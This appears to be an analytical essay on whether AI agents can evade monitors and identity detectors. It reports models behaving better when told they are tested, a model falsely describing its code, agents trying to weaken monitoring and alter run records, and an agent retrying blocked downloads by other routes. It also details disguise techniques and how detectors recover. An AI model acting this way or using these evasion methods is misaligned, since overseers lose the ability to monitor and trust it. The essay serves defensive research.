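There is much less evidence that models change a cue unprompted. In the most relevant result, 凤凰网 reports that agents in OpenAI's own tests wrote noticeably less reasoning after learning they were being monitored. This gives the monitor less to read, but it doesn't show that the agents left out anything incriminating or that the monitor's recall fell, since a shorter text can still contain the incriminating evidence.

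Models may also behave better when told that their behaviour is being measured. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had an obvious opportunity to cheat on a task. Adding a line at the start of the prompt stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour reduced the share of runs in which the model cheated from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%.

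The author calls the findings very tentative, since they come from a couple of days' work and a test of only the extra line that had seemed most telling in earlier experiments. Hsu and Arnesen found that telling their models about an evaluation had no significant effect, but that indicating what it measured did change behaviour. The extra line also indicated what the benchmark measured, so the two results may not conflict. The two experiments may also have used different models.

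If the effect is real, a developer who relied on recognisable tests would underestimate how much Fable 5.2 cheats in normal use. That is a serious problem for testing, but it isn't evasion of a monitor, because Fable 5.2 mostly stopped cheating instead of disguising it.

Another incident in the same post is closer to disguise. An automated grader had marked some of Fable 5.2's runs as cheating, and the author at first suspected faults in the grader because the model's account of its work was plausible. But the numbers the model gave when describing its solutions differed slightly from those in its code, and the difference materially affected what the solutions did. The false account nearly misled a person skimming the text, but the grader still flagged the runs. This fits with Anthropic's decision to keep the agent's prose from the monitor in Claude Code's auto mode. However, the incident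 is an anecdote, with no count of how often the model did this and no evidence that it was trying to evade a particular detector.

Poor reasoning in a model's text can mislead a monitor even if the model isn't trying to hide anything. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications like those Mythos 5 gave could make monitoring harder. If a model claims that its targets are simulated, the monitor has to judge whether the claim is true and whether it is the reason for the attack or only an excuse.

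According to 凤凰网, OpenAI has also reported that its agents tried to weaken its internal monitoring and alter their own run records, but their reasoning stayed legible and the evaluation organisation METR found no evidence of successful tampering with it. These agents interfered with the monitoring instead of disguising themselves, and they left their reasoning readable, which is probably the cue that a disguised agent would have had most reason to change.

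The cases still provide little evidence about whether agents could disguise themselves. OpenAI could report only the incidents it had found, and a successful disguise would not be among them.

### What obeying an instruction proves

People who trust current monitors can reply that when a model does something on instruction, this doesn't show that it is inclined to do it or can do it reliably. OpenAI accepts much of this objection in its March study. Its researchers write that a test would ideally examine whether models that naturally pursue misaligned goals can control their reasoning to avoid monitoring. Testing whether models can control their reasoning when a user tells them to is a practical substitute.

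An instruction to change the reasoning text makes evasion easier for the model. Without one, the model would need a goal that its developer would reject, and it would have to recognise that its reasoning might reveal that goal and decide to leave it out. The instruction gives the model a reason to change the text. It also specifies the change, so the model doesn't need the kind of knowledge that Hsu and Arnesen's models often lacked. A model that leaves out certain words because a researcher asked may simply be good at following instructions, which developers train models to do.

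The point about reliability is at least as strong, since a single exposed attempt can lead to an investigation. 凤凰网 reports that AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misconduct is hard to conceal or requires long reasoning. A model with imperfect control is most likely to make a mistake under those conditions.

However, the reply applies only when the model itself would have to be inclined to hide its conduct. If the person who writes an agent's instructions wants its conduct hidden, the model only has to follow those instructions, so tests of how well it does that measure the right thing. This is more common on websites than inside a developer, whose staff normally want the monitor to work.

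Training could also create an unintended inclination, for example if a developer penalised a model whenever its reasoning looked suspicious. OpenAI has committed to not applying such pressure directly to the reasoning of its frontier models, and lists it among the things that could make monitoring worse even while models have little deliberate control over their reasoning. The company also notes that its tests may underestimate this control, because they cover a narrow set of instructions and models control some features of their reasoning better than others.

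When models could barely follow instructions about their reasoning, a developer could argue that they would fail to hide a plan even if they tried. As models get better at controlling their reasoning, that argument weakens, and the developer has to rely more on evidence that its models are not inclined to hide anything. Much of that evidence comes from alignment tests, and in 96% of AISI's runs, Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test.

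## Published contests between disguised agents and detectors

The third premise was that an agent can change the cues that reveal it and still do its task, and the fourth was that the defender cannot restore detection with similar effort. Testing both requires one party to change how agents behave and another to respond. Researchers published several such experiments in 2026. Nearly all concern websites or chat services, where an operator or a harness maker disguises the agent, so we can learn less from them about a model that its own developer monitors.

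### Telling fourteen models apart

The fullest contest is in *Known By Their Actions*, from the University of Oxford. The researchers gave 14 models the same 1,050 tasks. In 600 of them, the model had to answer a question by browsing Wikipedia, and in the other 450 it had to find a product on Amazon. The tasks came from four existing benchmarks, two for each website. Nine of the models ran on the researchers' own machines, and the other five, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, ran on paid commercial services.

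Every model used the same harness, which showed it screenshots of the page but not its code. The researchers added a script to each page that recorded clicks, scrolling, key presses and page changes, as a website owner could. They reduced each session to 41 features, such as the average gap between two events and the share of clicks that landed on links. They trained a classifier on half the tasks, tuned it on a quarter and tested it on the rest.

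This classifier was used to predict which of 14 models an agent was running, on the assumption that every visitor was an agent. Its F1 score averaged 0.73 to 0.79 across the models, depending on the benchmark, compared with about 0.07 for guessing. The paper's headline figure of 96% is the score for one model, ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Lite, on one of the Wikipedia benchmarks. The lowest score for any model was 0.45.

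Because the harness was the same throughout, the differences must have come mostly from the models. The models ran on different servers, which could have affected their timing, but when the researchers ran three of them on two serving programs, a classifier trained on one program still scored at least 0.83 on the other. Most of the cues that separate agents from people come from the software around the model, but the model also leaves its own signature.

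A model's accuracy had little to do with how easily it could be identified. Across all 14 models, the correlation between the two was 0.14, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. UI-TARS, for example, answered only 3% of the questions correctly on one Wikipedia benchmark but was among the easiest to identify.

The paper casts the detector as the attacker, a malicious website that identifies a visiting model and then chooses an attack known to work on that model. A "defence" is therefore anything that hides the model's identity from the website, and a failed defence is a failed disguise. This framing doesn't change what the measurements mean, but it may have affected how much effort the researchers put into each side. They tested two simple disguises against a classifier they could retrain, and left stronger disguises to later work.

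### What happened when the agents changed

The first disguise added random delays between an agent's actions. The original classifier had relied mainly on timing, and its F1 score dropped sharply as the delays grew. Retraining it on delayed sessions restored most of its performance on all four benchmarks. The retrained classifier gave less weight to timing and more to the actions themselves.

For the second disguise, the researchers wrote a standard browsing procedure into the prompt, hoping that different models would then shop the same way. They tried this on four models with one of the Amazon benchmarks. They also ran six models in a second harness, Browser Use, to test whether a signature learned in one harness would carry over to another. An operator might change harness for ordinary reasons, but the change acted as a disguise. The table gives the F1 scores.

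| Change to the agents | Expected from guessing | Before the change | After the change | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt, Amazon | 0.25 | 0.917 | 0.443 | 0.955 |
| Different harness, Wikipedia | 0.17 | 0.795–0.812 | 0.099–0.104 | 0.750–0.777 |
| Different harness, Amazon | 0.17 | 0.807–0.827 | 0.164–0.214 | 0.738–0.808 |

The standard prompt cut the original classifier's score by more than half, but the retrained classifier scored higher than the original ever had. Retraining could not have helped if the prompt had made the four models behave alike. The researchers also conclude that the prompt must have changed how all four models behaved while leaving them as different from one another as before. A large drop in an existing detector's score is therefore weak evidence that a disguise will still work once the detector is retrained.

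Changing the harness reduced detection more. A classifier trained to recognise GPT-5.4 in one harness did no better than chance when the same model ran in the other. Training on sessions from both harnesses brought the score back to between 0.74 and 0.81.

That recovery was slightly incomplete. The classifier trained on both harnesses scored 0.02 to 0.07 lower than classifiers trained on only one, and a classifier trained on both the old and the new prompt did slightly worse on each than one trained on that prompt alone. These losses are small, but each classifier covered only two kinds of behaviour. Lotto and colleagues had a similar problem with four kinds of artificial typing, and the Oxford experiment does not show how the loss would grow with ten or twenty harnesses. Adding candidate models also made the task harder. The score on one Wikipedia benchmark fell from 0.97 with two models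 to 0.78 with all 14.

Nobody changed the agents again after the researchers retrained the classifier, so the contest also lasted only one exchange. The fourth premise is about whether a defender can recover every time, and this experiment shows only that a defender who has examples of a change can recover from it once.

The paper offers even less evidence on the third premise, because it gives no success rates for the delayed agents or for those with the standard prompt. A hypothetical average delay of two seconds would add more than three minutes to a session with 100 actions. That might not matter to an operator who runs thousands of sessions at once, but a customer waiting for a booking would notice. The standard prompt might have made the models better or worse at shopping, so without a success rate we cannot say whether using it as a disguise had a drawback.

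### What the defender needs before it can retrain

Retraining a detector requires collecting and labelling sessions before fitting the classifier. In *Known By Their Actions*, fitting the classifier to all 14 models took about three seconds, but collecting the sessions took about three days. The text from the five commercial models cost $2,890, or about 55 cents for each of their 5,250 sessions. The sessions in the second harness cost another $680.

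A defender could use less data, since the classifier came close to its best performance with under a third of the training sessions, or about 175 for each model. At 55 cents per session, adding a new commercial model would cost roughly $100, which few companies that run a large website would find expensive.

The Oxford researchers ran the agents themselves, so they could produce as many labelled sessions as they liked. A website can do the same with a product that anyone can buy, by running it on its own pages. If an operator keeps a disguise private, the website would instead have to find the disguised sessions among its real visitors, which its old detector can no longer do. The researchers accept that a private or changing prompt could increase the amount of data needed, but they did not measure by how much.

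The website also has to detect that something has changed. The researchers tested a version of this by leaving each model out of the training data in turn and checking whether the classifier could identify its sessions as unfamiliar. The AUROC was above 0.6 for most models and highest for GPT-5.4, at 0.84. Seed 2.0 Lite was the easiest model to identify once the classifier had trained on it, but when the researchers left it out, detection was worse than guessing on three of the four benchmarks. On those three, the classifier tended to rate its sessions as more typical of the known models than the known models' own sessions.

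That test used new models rather than disguised ones, so it is only indirect evidence about evasion. But it suggests that a detector can be wrong about an unfamiliar agent without warning its owner, who then would not know to do the three seconds of retraining.

Training examples from one website also helped little on another. A classifier trained on Wikipedia scored 0.30 on Amazon, and one trained on Amazon scored 0.26 on Wikipedia. Even on a single website, a classifier trained on one benchmark scored only between 0.41 and 0.56 on the other. Training on both benchmarks for a website raised the scores to between 0.71 and 0.81. A website therefore needs training examples from its own pages that cover the range of things visitors do there.

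If every website has to collect its own examples, each pays that fixed cost separately, while an operator might develop one disguise and use it on all of them. Security companies that protect many websites could spread some of the expense across them, as large email providers did with spam filters. The Oxford study did not test whether one disguise would work equally well on different websites, so we do not know which side gains more from scale.

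### Disguises that left the main cue alone

In the Munich trial by Choudhary and colleagues, the detectors did not need retraining. The agent was Anthropic's Claude, which controlled Chrome through the automation program Playwright. The researchers recorded 1,025 sessions without a disguise and 1,274 with one. The disguises ranged from simple rules for making movements and pauses look human, to pointer movements generated by a neural network, to replays of real people's movements. The network was trained on more than 14,000 recorded segments of human movement.

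The only agents in the detectors' training data were undisguised, but the detectors still labelled every disguised session as an agent. The disguises changed the path and rhythm of the pointer, but the agent still acted through Playwright, which does not generate all the events that a physical mouse does. More elaborate imitation of human movement made no difference because the detectors could rely on those missing events. Unlike in the Oxford study, where the defender lost the signal and then recovered it, the evader here never removed the signal despite considerable work.

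Choudhary and colleagues count 22,990 predictions without a miss and calculate from them that recall is almost certainly above 99.98%. But those predictions come from 2,299 sessions, each classified ten times by differently trained detectors, and classifying the same session again provides little new evidence about other sessions. If *n* independent cases contain no misses and the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of that outcome is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. The true miss rate could therefore plausibly be as high as 0.24% for the 1,274 disguised sessions and 0.57% for the 524 sessions with replayed human movements, though either rate would be very good for most websites.

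The bigger uncertainty is whether the result holds elsewhere. The trial used one model, one automation program and simulated bots, and its people solved CAPTCHAs while its agents did ten other web tasks. To check whether the detectors were only distinguishing between the tasks, the researchers removed the features most closely tied to the task, and the detectors still identified every agent. But one remaining feature was how often the pointer moved, and a person solving a visual puzzle may move it far more than a person filling in a form. Comparing people and agents on the same tasks would settle whether the difference in tasks explains the result.

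Choudhary and colleagues expect their finding to extend to other automation programs that control the browser through the same underlying protocol, but they say nobody has tested this yet. Their trial did not include agents that control a computer in other ways, and they think detecting those would probably require different methods. In *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?*, Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues (2026) report that a purpose-built agent passed all the checks they tested only when they had changed both its browser and its behaviour.

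Results from the companies that sell detectors are harder to use. Resemble AI announced in October 2026 that its new product caught at least 98.8% of disguised agents in the company's own test, while six widely used tools caught 3.1% to 14.8%. Rijo (2026) points out in *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents* that the company did not disclose how many sessions it tested, which agents it used or how often its product mistakes a person for an agent.

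### Recognising an agent by how it talks

Chat agents can be identified by their wording, even though they have no pointer to track. White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, studied whether a classifier could detect when two conversations came from the same agent, meaning the same model with the same system prompt (the operator's hidden instructions). Such a classifier could help an investigator link scam accounts, or help a customer find out whether a supplier had quietly changed its chatbot.

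A "detective" model held ordinary conversations with agents built from six models and 40 system prompts, producing 240,000 transcripts. The classifier read two transcripts at a time. Its AUROC on system prompts not used in its training was 0.77 from one pair of conversations, 0.83 from five and 0.94 from fifty.

A different model disguised the agent by rewording each of its replies, which lowered the classifier's AUROC by 0.10. With ten pairs of reworded conversations, however, the AUROC was 0.94. This required no retraining and no labelled reworded text, because collecting more conversations made up for the weaker signal.

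White and colleagues tested rewording on only one model, GPT-4.1 nano, with 700 pairs of conversations. That model was already fairly easy to recognise, with an AUROC of around 0.9 from a single pair, which probably explains why ten reworded pairs did as well as fifty ordinary pairs in the main test. If the model were harder to recognise, the defender might need many more conversations to recover.

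More conversations also help less than one might expect. Suppose that the scores for matching and non-matching pairs both follow normal distributions with the same spread, and that their averages are *d* standard deviations apart. If the defender averages the scores from *k* independent pairs, then:

AUROC = Φ(d√k / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Starting from 0.77 with one pair, this formula gives about 0.95 with five pairs and almost 1 with fifty. The measured figures of 0.83 and 0.94 are much lower, so the errors cannot be independent. Some system prompts presumably produce agents that talk so similarly that further conversation adds little.

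An AUROC of 0.94 may still be too low in practice. With fifty pairs of ordinary conversations, the classifier caught 76% of matches at a false-alarm rate of 7.3%. With one pair, it caught 37% at a false-alarm rate of 9.5%. An investigator comparing a few suspicious accounts could use the classifier, but a platform comparing millions of conversations would get far too many false alarms.

How many conversations an investigator can hold depends on who is being investigated. White and colleagues consider fifty practical for a customer auditing a commercial service, which anyone can query as often as they like, and suggest three to five for a scammer. An operator who rewords replies needs a second model call for each one, which adds expense and delay. Rewording might also make a scam less convincing or a support agent less helpful.

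The classifier also worked on agents that the researchers had not built. On conversations with five airlines' chatbots, with the airlines' names and flight details removed or replaced, it reached an AUROC of 0.87 from short excerpts and 0.93 when the researchers combined many of them. On conversations with real scam accounts it reached 0.96. That fell to 0.81 when the researchers removed messages shared by the two conversations in a pair, because much of the original score came from scammers reusing scripts that they could have changed.

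### Recognising an agent by its mistakes

Another detector is based on how agents recover from errors. In *AgentTrace*, Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2026) consider a customer who has paid for an agent that runs on GPT-4o, but whose supplier may have substituted a different model. They ran GPT-4o and five possible substitutes in the same harness, and instructed each substitute to claim to be GPT-4o and conceal its real identity.

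The detector instructs the agent to pass an unusual string of characters to a tool unchanged. Some models garble certain strings because of how they divide text into tokens, the short units they process. When this happens, the tool rejects the request and the agent tries to correct it. The detector records the first error and the order of the attempted repairs, then compares them with profiles of the candidate models.

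The detector identified the model correctly in 96.0% of trials with 50 such strings, 92.8% with ten and 65.2% with one. A classifier based on writing style was right only 29.6% of the time. That classifier recognised the real GPT-4o in 94% of trials, but its F1 score for GPT-4o was just 0.48, so only about a third of the agents it labelled GPT-4o really were. Under the instruction to lie, it accepted about 40% of the substitutes as GPT-4o.

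Much of the information came from the sequence of repairs. With only the first error, the detector was 66.8% accurate and did no better than chance at telling a small model from a large one in the same family, because both divide text in the same way. Its accuracy was 77.0% when it counted the repairs but ignored their order. The smaller Llama model tended to get stuck repeating a bad correction, while the larger one usually found a correction that worked.

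A single instruction was enough to disguise the agent from the style classifier, but it changed only what the agent said about itself and not how it handled errors. The result shows that a defender can overcome a known disguise by switching to a cue that the disguise doesn't affect. It doesn't show how well the new cue would work against an operator who knew about it. Zhao and colleagues kept the harness fixed, and they acknowledge that software between the model and its tools could suppress part of the signal. They also tested fairly old models, and newer ones may garble fewer strings.

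The method also places demands on the defender, who needs access to every candidate model to build the profiles and must be able to observe the agent's tool calls and the resulting errors. A website that records only clicks and keystrokes could not use it in this form.

### Monitors that look for misconduct

All the detectors so far identify an agent, whether or not it has done anything wrong. The Oxford researchers' recovery would be harder to repeat with a monitor that looks for sabotage, because its developer has very few real cases to train it on. The developer can stage sabotage to produce examples, much as a website can run an agent on its own pages. But the developer can't be sure that staged sabotage resembles the real thing, whereas the website knows it is running the same product its visitors use. Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor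 Evaluators*, found that one monitor's measured miss rate varied widely depending on how researchers had generated the simulated attacks.

### Who paid what

The table below lists each side's costs, separating the evader's fixed costs from its costs per use. Blank cells mark unknown costs.

| Change in behaviour | Source | Evader's fixed cost | Evader's cost per use | Loss of task success | Defender's cost of recovery |
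|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random delays | *Known By Their Actions* | | Extra time | | Delayed sessions to train on, and seconds of computing |
| Standard prompt | *Known By Their Actions* | Writing one prompt | | | Sessions with the new prompt, and seconds of computing |
| Different harness | *Known By Their Actions* | | | | $680 for sessions in the second harness, and seconds of computing |
| Artificial or replayed pointer movements | Choudhary and colleagues | Collecting human recordings and, for some disguises, training a network | | | None, since detection never fell |
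| Reworded replies | White and colleagues | | One more model call per reply | | Ten pairs of conversations instead of one |
| False claim of identity | Zhao and colleagues | Writing one instruction | | | Profiles of six models, then 10 to 50 test strings per check |

The defender's effort looks modest in every row, but it excludes the work of discovering an unfamiliar disguise, because in each study the same researchers created both the disguise and the response to it. The effort of using a disguise depends heavily on how often the disguised agent still completes its task, and the column for that rate is empty.

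## Signals that are costly to fake, and what they cost the defender

The fourth premise was that the defender cannot restore detection with similar effort. Retraining restored it in some published contests, but only once, and only where the defender had examples of the disguise. The premise would fail more clearly if the defender relied on a signal that no disguise could remove, because detection would not be lost.

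A costly signal is one that an agent cannot change without failing its task or breaking a safeguard outside its reach. An agent testing whether a stolen password works has to submit it, so it cannot avoid making the login attempt. An agent posing as OpenAI's on a website that checks cryptographic signatures would need OpenAI's private key. In the formula for the cost of evasion, F/n + m + ℓ, avoiding the login attempt would make ℓ, the value lost through the disguise, equal to the task's whole value. Forging the signature would add the cost of stealing the key to F, the fixed cost.

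Whether a safeguard can be tampered with depends on who is trying to evade it. A log on a company laptop may be safe from an agent but not from the employee who runs the agent and has administrator rights.

### Records of what the agent did

A website's server records each request as it arrives, and the visitor normally can't edit that record. A developer can get similar protection by having the harness write its log somewhere the agent doesn't have permission to change. This precaution is sensible because OpenAI's agents have tried to alter their own run records.

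Records of what visitors do can expose traffic that otherwise looks normal. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports findings from Cequence, which sells bot protection. At one global consumer brand, behavioural analysis stopped 3.51 million unauthorised login attempts in 31 days. About 82% of that traffic had scored too low to trigger conventional bot detection. The article gives no false-alarm rate, so we cannot tell how many real customers the analysis also stopped.

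Records can also help a company find agents that its staff set up without permission. In Zorz's (2026) interview *AI agent detection signals that still work when agents look human*, the chief executive of Resemble AI says these agents use the employee's own credentials, so in most logs they look like a very busy employee. He would start with the identity provider, the service that manages staff logins. An agent that connects to email or a calendar needs a token, and the provider keeps a record of the employee's consent.

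Even a complete record isn't enough to determine whether an action was misconduct, and it can prevent harm only if a monitor checks each action before it takes effect.

### Limits that work without recognising the agent

A website can limit the damage without knowing what kind of visitor it has. Loosemore (2026) warns in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and established businesses, that some agents will work through a customer's ordinary browser or app and may be indistinguishable from the customer. He recommends safeguards on any action with serious consequences, such as a spending cap, a fresh request for the customer's confirmation, a receipt and a way to undo the result. A $50 cap stops a $500 payment whether a person, an authorised agent or a thief makes it, and changing the typing or timing doesn't get around it.

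The confirmation request protects the customer only if it goes somewhere the agent cannot answer it. Spending caps also still allow some harm. A thief with 10,000 hijacked accounts, each capped at $50 a day, could take up to $500,000 a day, so the website would need to detect the pattern across accounts. A spending cap does not help a publisher that objects to agents copying its articles. The publisher would have to limit how many pages a visitor can read, which would also annoy its keenest human readers.

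Developers can apply the same idea by giving an agent only the credentials its task requires. If the agent oversteps, it has less to misuse, even when the monitor misses what it is doing. The drawback is that the agent will sometimes have to ask for more access to finish legitimate work.

Honest users bear much of the burden of these limits, so it matters where a website puts them. Cequence recommends reserving extra checks for payments, changes of payee and changes to who controls an account. In its mid-October sample of 281,627 agent visits, 85% involved only reading pages or comparing products, and most of those would not trigger one of these checks.

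### Signed identity

Web Bot Auth, the scheme for signing an agent's requests, aims to make identity costly to fake. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the current draft, which a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, adopted in September 2026. It works as follows:

1. The company that provides an agent creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address it controls.
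2. The agent signs each request with the private key and includes the web address.
3. The website fetches the public key from that address and checks the signature. It can store the key for later requests.
4. If the signature is valid, the website can treat the address as the agent's identity and decide whether to allow, limit or block it.

Anyone can copy the name that a browser sends with its requests, but forging a signature requires the private key. Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke a stolen key. The key's owner can only remove the matching public key from its published list and wait for websites to refresh their stored copies (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Web Bot Auth*).

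Meunier and Major note that a valid signature proves that someone who holds the key signed the message, but not that the agent is harmless or that anybody authorised the request. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, similarly argues that knowing who an agent is doesn't settle whether to let it in.

The scheme's main weakness is that the draft makes signing voluntary. The draft also does not try to stop an agent from abandoning one address and setting up another. It is meant for honest agents that want websites to recognise them. A signature is hard to forge but easy to leave out, and a website can infer very little from a missing one, because neither people nor most agents sign their requests. *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the security company Arkose Labs found no verified identity in 97.7% of the legitimate agent sessions it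 recorded between July and September 2026.

Even companies that use the scheme may sign only part of their traffic. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests, but Google signs only some of its agent's requests and calls the system experimental. Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* that Meta's personal agent, Muse, began signing some requests around 12 October. A researcher at DataDome, which sells bot protection, made the observation. He saw relatively few signed requests and concluded that websites still needed to recognise agents by their browser features.

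A website could refuse automated visitors that don't sign, but it would first have to recognise them as automated by their behaviour. ASIS International's *Defending Against Online Fraud in the Age of Agentic AI* warns that relying only on agents that identify themselves would leave a large gap, since malicious ones will probably follow the same steps as ordinary customers. A more promising approach is to reward signing, for example by letting agents that sign make more requests. Honest agents would then have a reason to sign, and the website would have less unidentified traffic to examine. Sender authentication gave email providers a similar benefit, although it didn't identify spam by itself.

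Signing also identifies the service but not the customer using it. If one person misuses a shared agent, blocking the service also blocks everyone else who uses it. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, describes a new Hashed User ID that lets a website act against a single account.

### Bots that pose as AI agents

The lack of signatures makes it easy to impersonate an agent. In one week of October 2026, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a widely used consumer agent, all of which went to the sign-in page and returned errors. Pogorelec reports that this was credential stuffing, in which attackers try stolen usernames and passwords in bulk. The impostor made about 1.5 times as many visits as all the genuine agents Cequence counted across five industries that week.

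DataDome found impersonation on a larger scale. It counted 16.4 million requests that falsely used the name of Meta's crawler, Meta-externalagent, and 7.9 million that falsely used ChatGPT-User, according to IT Brief New Zealand. *Hackers Impersonate 32 AI Bots to Hunt for Exposed Credentials* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a single scanner that posed as 32 AI bots.

Signatures could stop much of this if genuine agents always used them, because a website could then reject any unsigned visit in their name. If a company signs only some of its requests, an unsigned one might still be real. Even without signatures, login attempts gave the marketplace a signal that was hard to fake, because the attackers could change the name on their requests but still had to try to log in to test passwords.

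### Tests that the defender chooses

A defender can also create situations in which an agent has to reveal something to get what it wants. In *AgentTrace*, the researchers could give their agent instructions, but a company under attack has no such control over an intruder. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) therefore built honeypots, which are decoy services meant to attract attackers. The decoys offered something that looked valuable, such as fake credentials, if the agent met certain conditions. One condition was that the agent name its model and write a change record, the kind of note that engineers file before altering a system. The defender saw only what reached the decoy, not the agent's reasoning or tool calls.

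The researchers ran simulated attacks with 15 models. Three of the decoys asked for the model's name, and taking the first plausible answer identified the model in 84% to 90% of runs, depending on the decoy. Two of them also collected writing, which a classifier compared with samples from known models. The writing alone identified the model in 45% of runs on one decoy and 54% on the other, compared with about 7% for guessing. Accuracy rose to between 90% and 92% when the researchers used the name if there was a plausible one and the writing otherwise. That range held when they tested on a harness or a type of attack left out of the training data.

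A fourth decoy identified the harness from technical habits, such as how it handles a slow request. It was right in 92% of runs across four harnesses, using rules the researchers had written before the runs began. One of the four, Claude Code, ran only with Claude Opus 5, and that model ran in no other harness, so the result for Claude Code could partly reflect the model.

Most of the accuracy came from agents giving their real names, which an operator can easily forbid. The test covered six models and one type of attack, instructing each agent to give a false name.

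| Method | Correct with no instruction | Correct when told to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Name the agent gave | 95% | 8% |
| Writing alone | 81% | 77% |
| Name only if the defender has samples of that model's writing, otherwise writing | | 79% |

The rule in the last row was simple to add and required no retraining. But all the false names belonged to models outside the defender's collection, so the 79% applies only to such names. The instruction also covered names, not writing style, and the result doesn't show how the classifier would do against an operator who knew about the classifier. The 77% comes from only six models and one type of attack, so it is a weaker guide to the value of writing alone than the 45% and 54% from the main test.

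The agent has to write something to get the credentials, so it can't withhold text without giving them up. It may still be able to change its style easily, since many styles would satisfy the decoy. The study identifies the model but not its purpose. This matters less for a honeypot than for a real website, because honest visitors have little reason to ask a decoy for credentials. A honeypot also detects only the agents that find it. The tests were done in a laboratory and included few proprietary models, because the most capable ones would not carry out the attacks.

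Updating the test to cover another model takes only a few sample attacks, but designing a new decoy takes more work. The researchers had a group of AI agents write each decoy, run 15 simulated attacks on every version and revise it.

### Whether to keep the cues secret

Pasquini and colleagues call deception a "depreciating asset" because a technique loses its effect as it becomes public. They nevertheless released their code and the system that produces new decoys. Their results show that an obvious test can fail. As a comparison, they planted a direct instruction in a service, telling the agent to report its identity. In 30 runs, every agent recognised this as an attempt to manipulate it, and none gave its real model name. The decoy's built-in request for a name succeeded in 14 of 15 runs.

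Keeping a detector's workings secret increases the one-time effort an evader needs to find out what to change. Lowd and Meek's results on repeated testing suggest that secrecy helps most when the evader gets few attempts and cannot see the detector's verdicts.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking a detector. Resemble AI's test is hard to judge because it is undisclosed, whereas Choudhary and colleagues published enough detail for readers to question their perfect scores. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method and its error rates but show the current settings and decoys only to independent evaluators, in confidence.

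Signals that are hard to fake need much less secrecy. The design of Web Bot Auth is public, and only the private keys have to stay secret. A bank can announce its spending cap without weakening it.

### Checking one kind of evidence against another

An agent that changes one cue may leave another that contradicts it. The day after a major consumer platform launched a personal agent in September 2026, a telecom company began receiving new automated traffic that presented itself as an ordinary desktop browser. Within three weeks it grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. It signed in, passed multi-factor authentication, reviewed bills and put devices in baskets.

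When a new browser version came out, the telecom company's customers took about two weeks to adopt it. In the new traffic, the version's share rose from almost none to about 98% in 48 hours. Pogorelec reports that Cequence inferred that one operator was updating a fleet of browsers in the cloud. No single session would have revealed this, because the evidence was how one group of visitors differed from all the others. Cequence classed more than 270,000 of the transactions as automated but not malicious, and the company let the traffic continue under monitoring.

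Two cues provide independent evidence only if one change cannot remove both. The redundant cues in Choudhary and colleagues' trial were not independent, because they came from the same automation software. A login record on the website's server, a signature that depends on a private key and a pattern across thousands of visitors have less in common, but combining them takes more work because different teams or companies may hold them.

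### How false alarms add up

Suppose a website or developer monitors a million sessions, 1,000 of them harmful, using a detector with 99% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate. The detector catches 990 of the harmful sessions but also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so only about 9% of its alarms are correct.

In general, if *b* is the share of sessions that are harmful, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, then:

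share of alarms that are right = br / (br + (1 − b)f)

When harm is rare, the false-alarm rate matters far more than a small gain in recall. The table compares the detector with two alternatives. In the last column, the defender acts only if two independent checks both raise an alarm.

| | One check, 1% false alarms | One check, 0.1% false alarms | Two checks, each with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
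| Harmful sessions caught | 990 | 990 | 980 |
| Harmful sessions missed | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| False alarms | 9,990 | 999 | 100 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 9% | 50% | 91% |

If a person spent five minutes on each alarm, reviewing the alarms from the single check with a 1% false alarm rate would take 915 hours, or about 55 minutes for each harmful session found. Blocking flagged sessions automatically would save that time but interrupt 9,990 harmless ones. The second check would help enormously if it were independent of the first, but real checks rarely are, because a harmless session that looks strange to one detector will often look strange to another.

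Error rates should also specify whether they are per tool call or per session. Anthropic's coding monitor wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary tool calls. If those errors were independent, an honest session with 100 calls would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one wrong block.

### Honest agents that look like attackers

Ordinary AI agents already trigger security rules meant to catch attackers. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers*, published in July 2026, examines a week of June data from the company's security software on Windows computers. It counts the machines on which coding agents, such as Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex, triggered rules that block an action. Rules about access to credentials accounted for 56.2% of these triggers, and rules about running suspicious commands or programs for 28.8%.

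In one case, an agent used a popular add-on to control a web browser, and the add-on decrypted the browser's stored data. Sophos considers this almost certainly harmless but says its rule was right to block it. In another, Codex tried to download a Python installer from the official website. When Sophos's software blocked the download command, Codex tried several variations and then a different tool, which the software also blocked. This kind of persistence used to help distinguish a human intruder from a simple script, but agents doing legitimate work now routinely persist this way too.

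This weakens a detector even though nobody is trying to evade it. The defender can relax a rule and risk missing real intruders, or keep it and interrupt legitimate work. Sophos had to adjust a rule more than five years old because agents were writing commands in a format that had once suggested an attack. It plans to keep other rules as they are because it considers the actions risky whoever performs them. Those rules work as limits on access, since they no longer depend on telling an attacker from an assistant.

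Sophos sells this kind of detection, so it has an interest in presenting its rules as necessary and well designed. Its percentages show how the triggers were divided among types of rule. Readers cannot calculate a false-alarm rate from them without the total number of agents or sessions. The company itself says the change is "not large yet".

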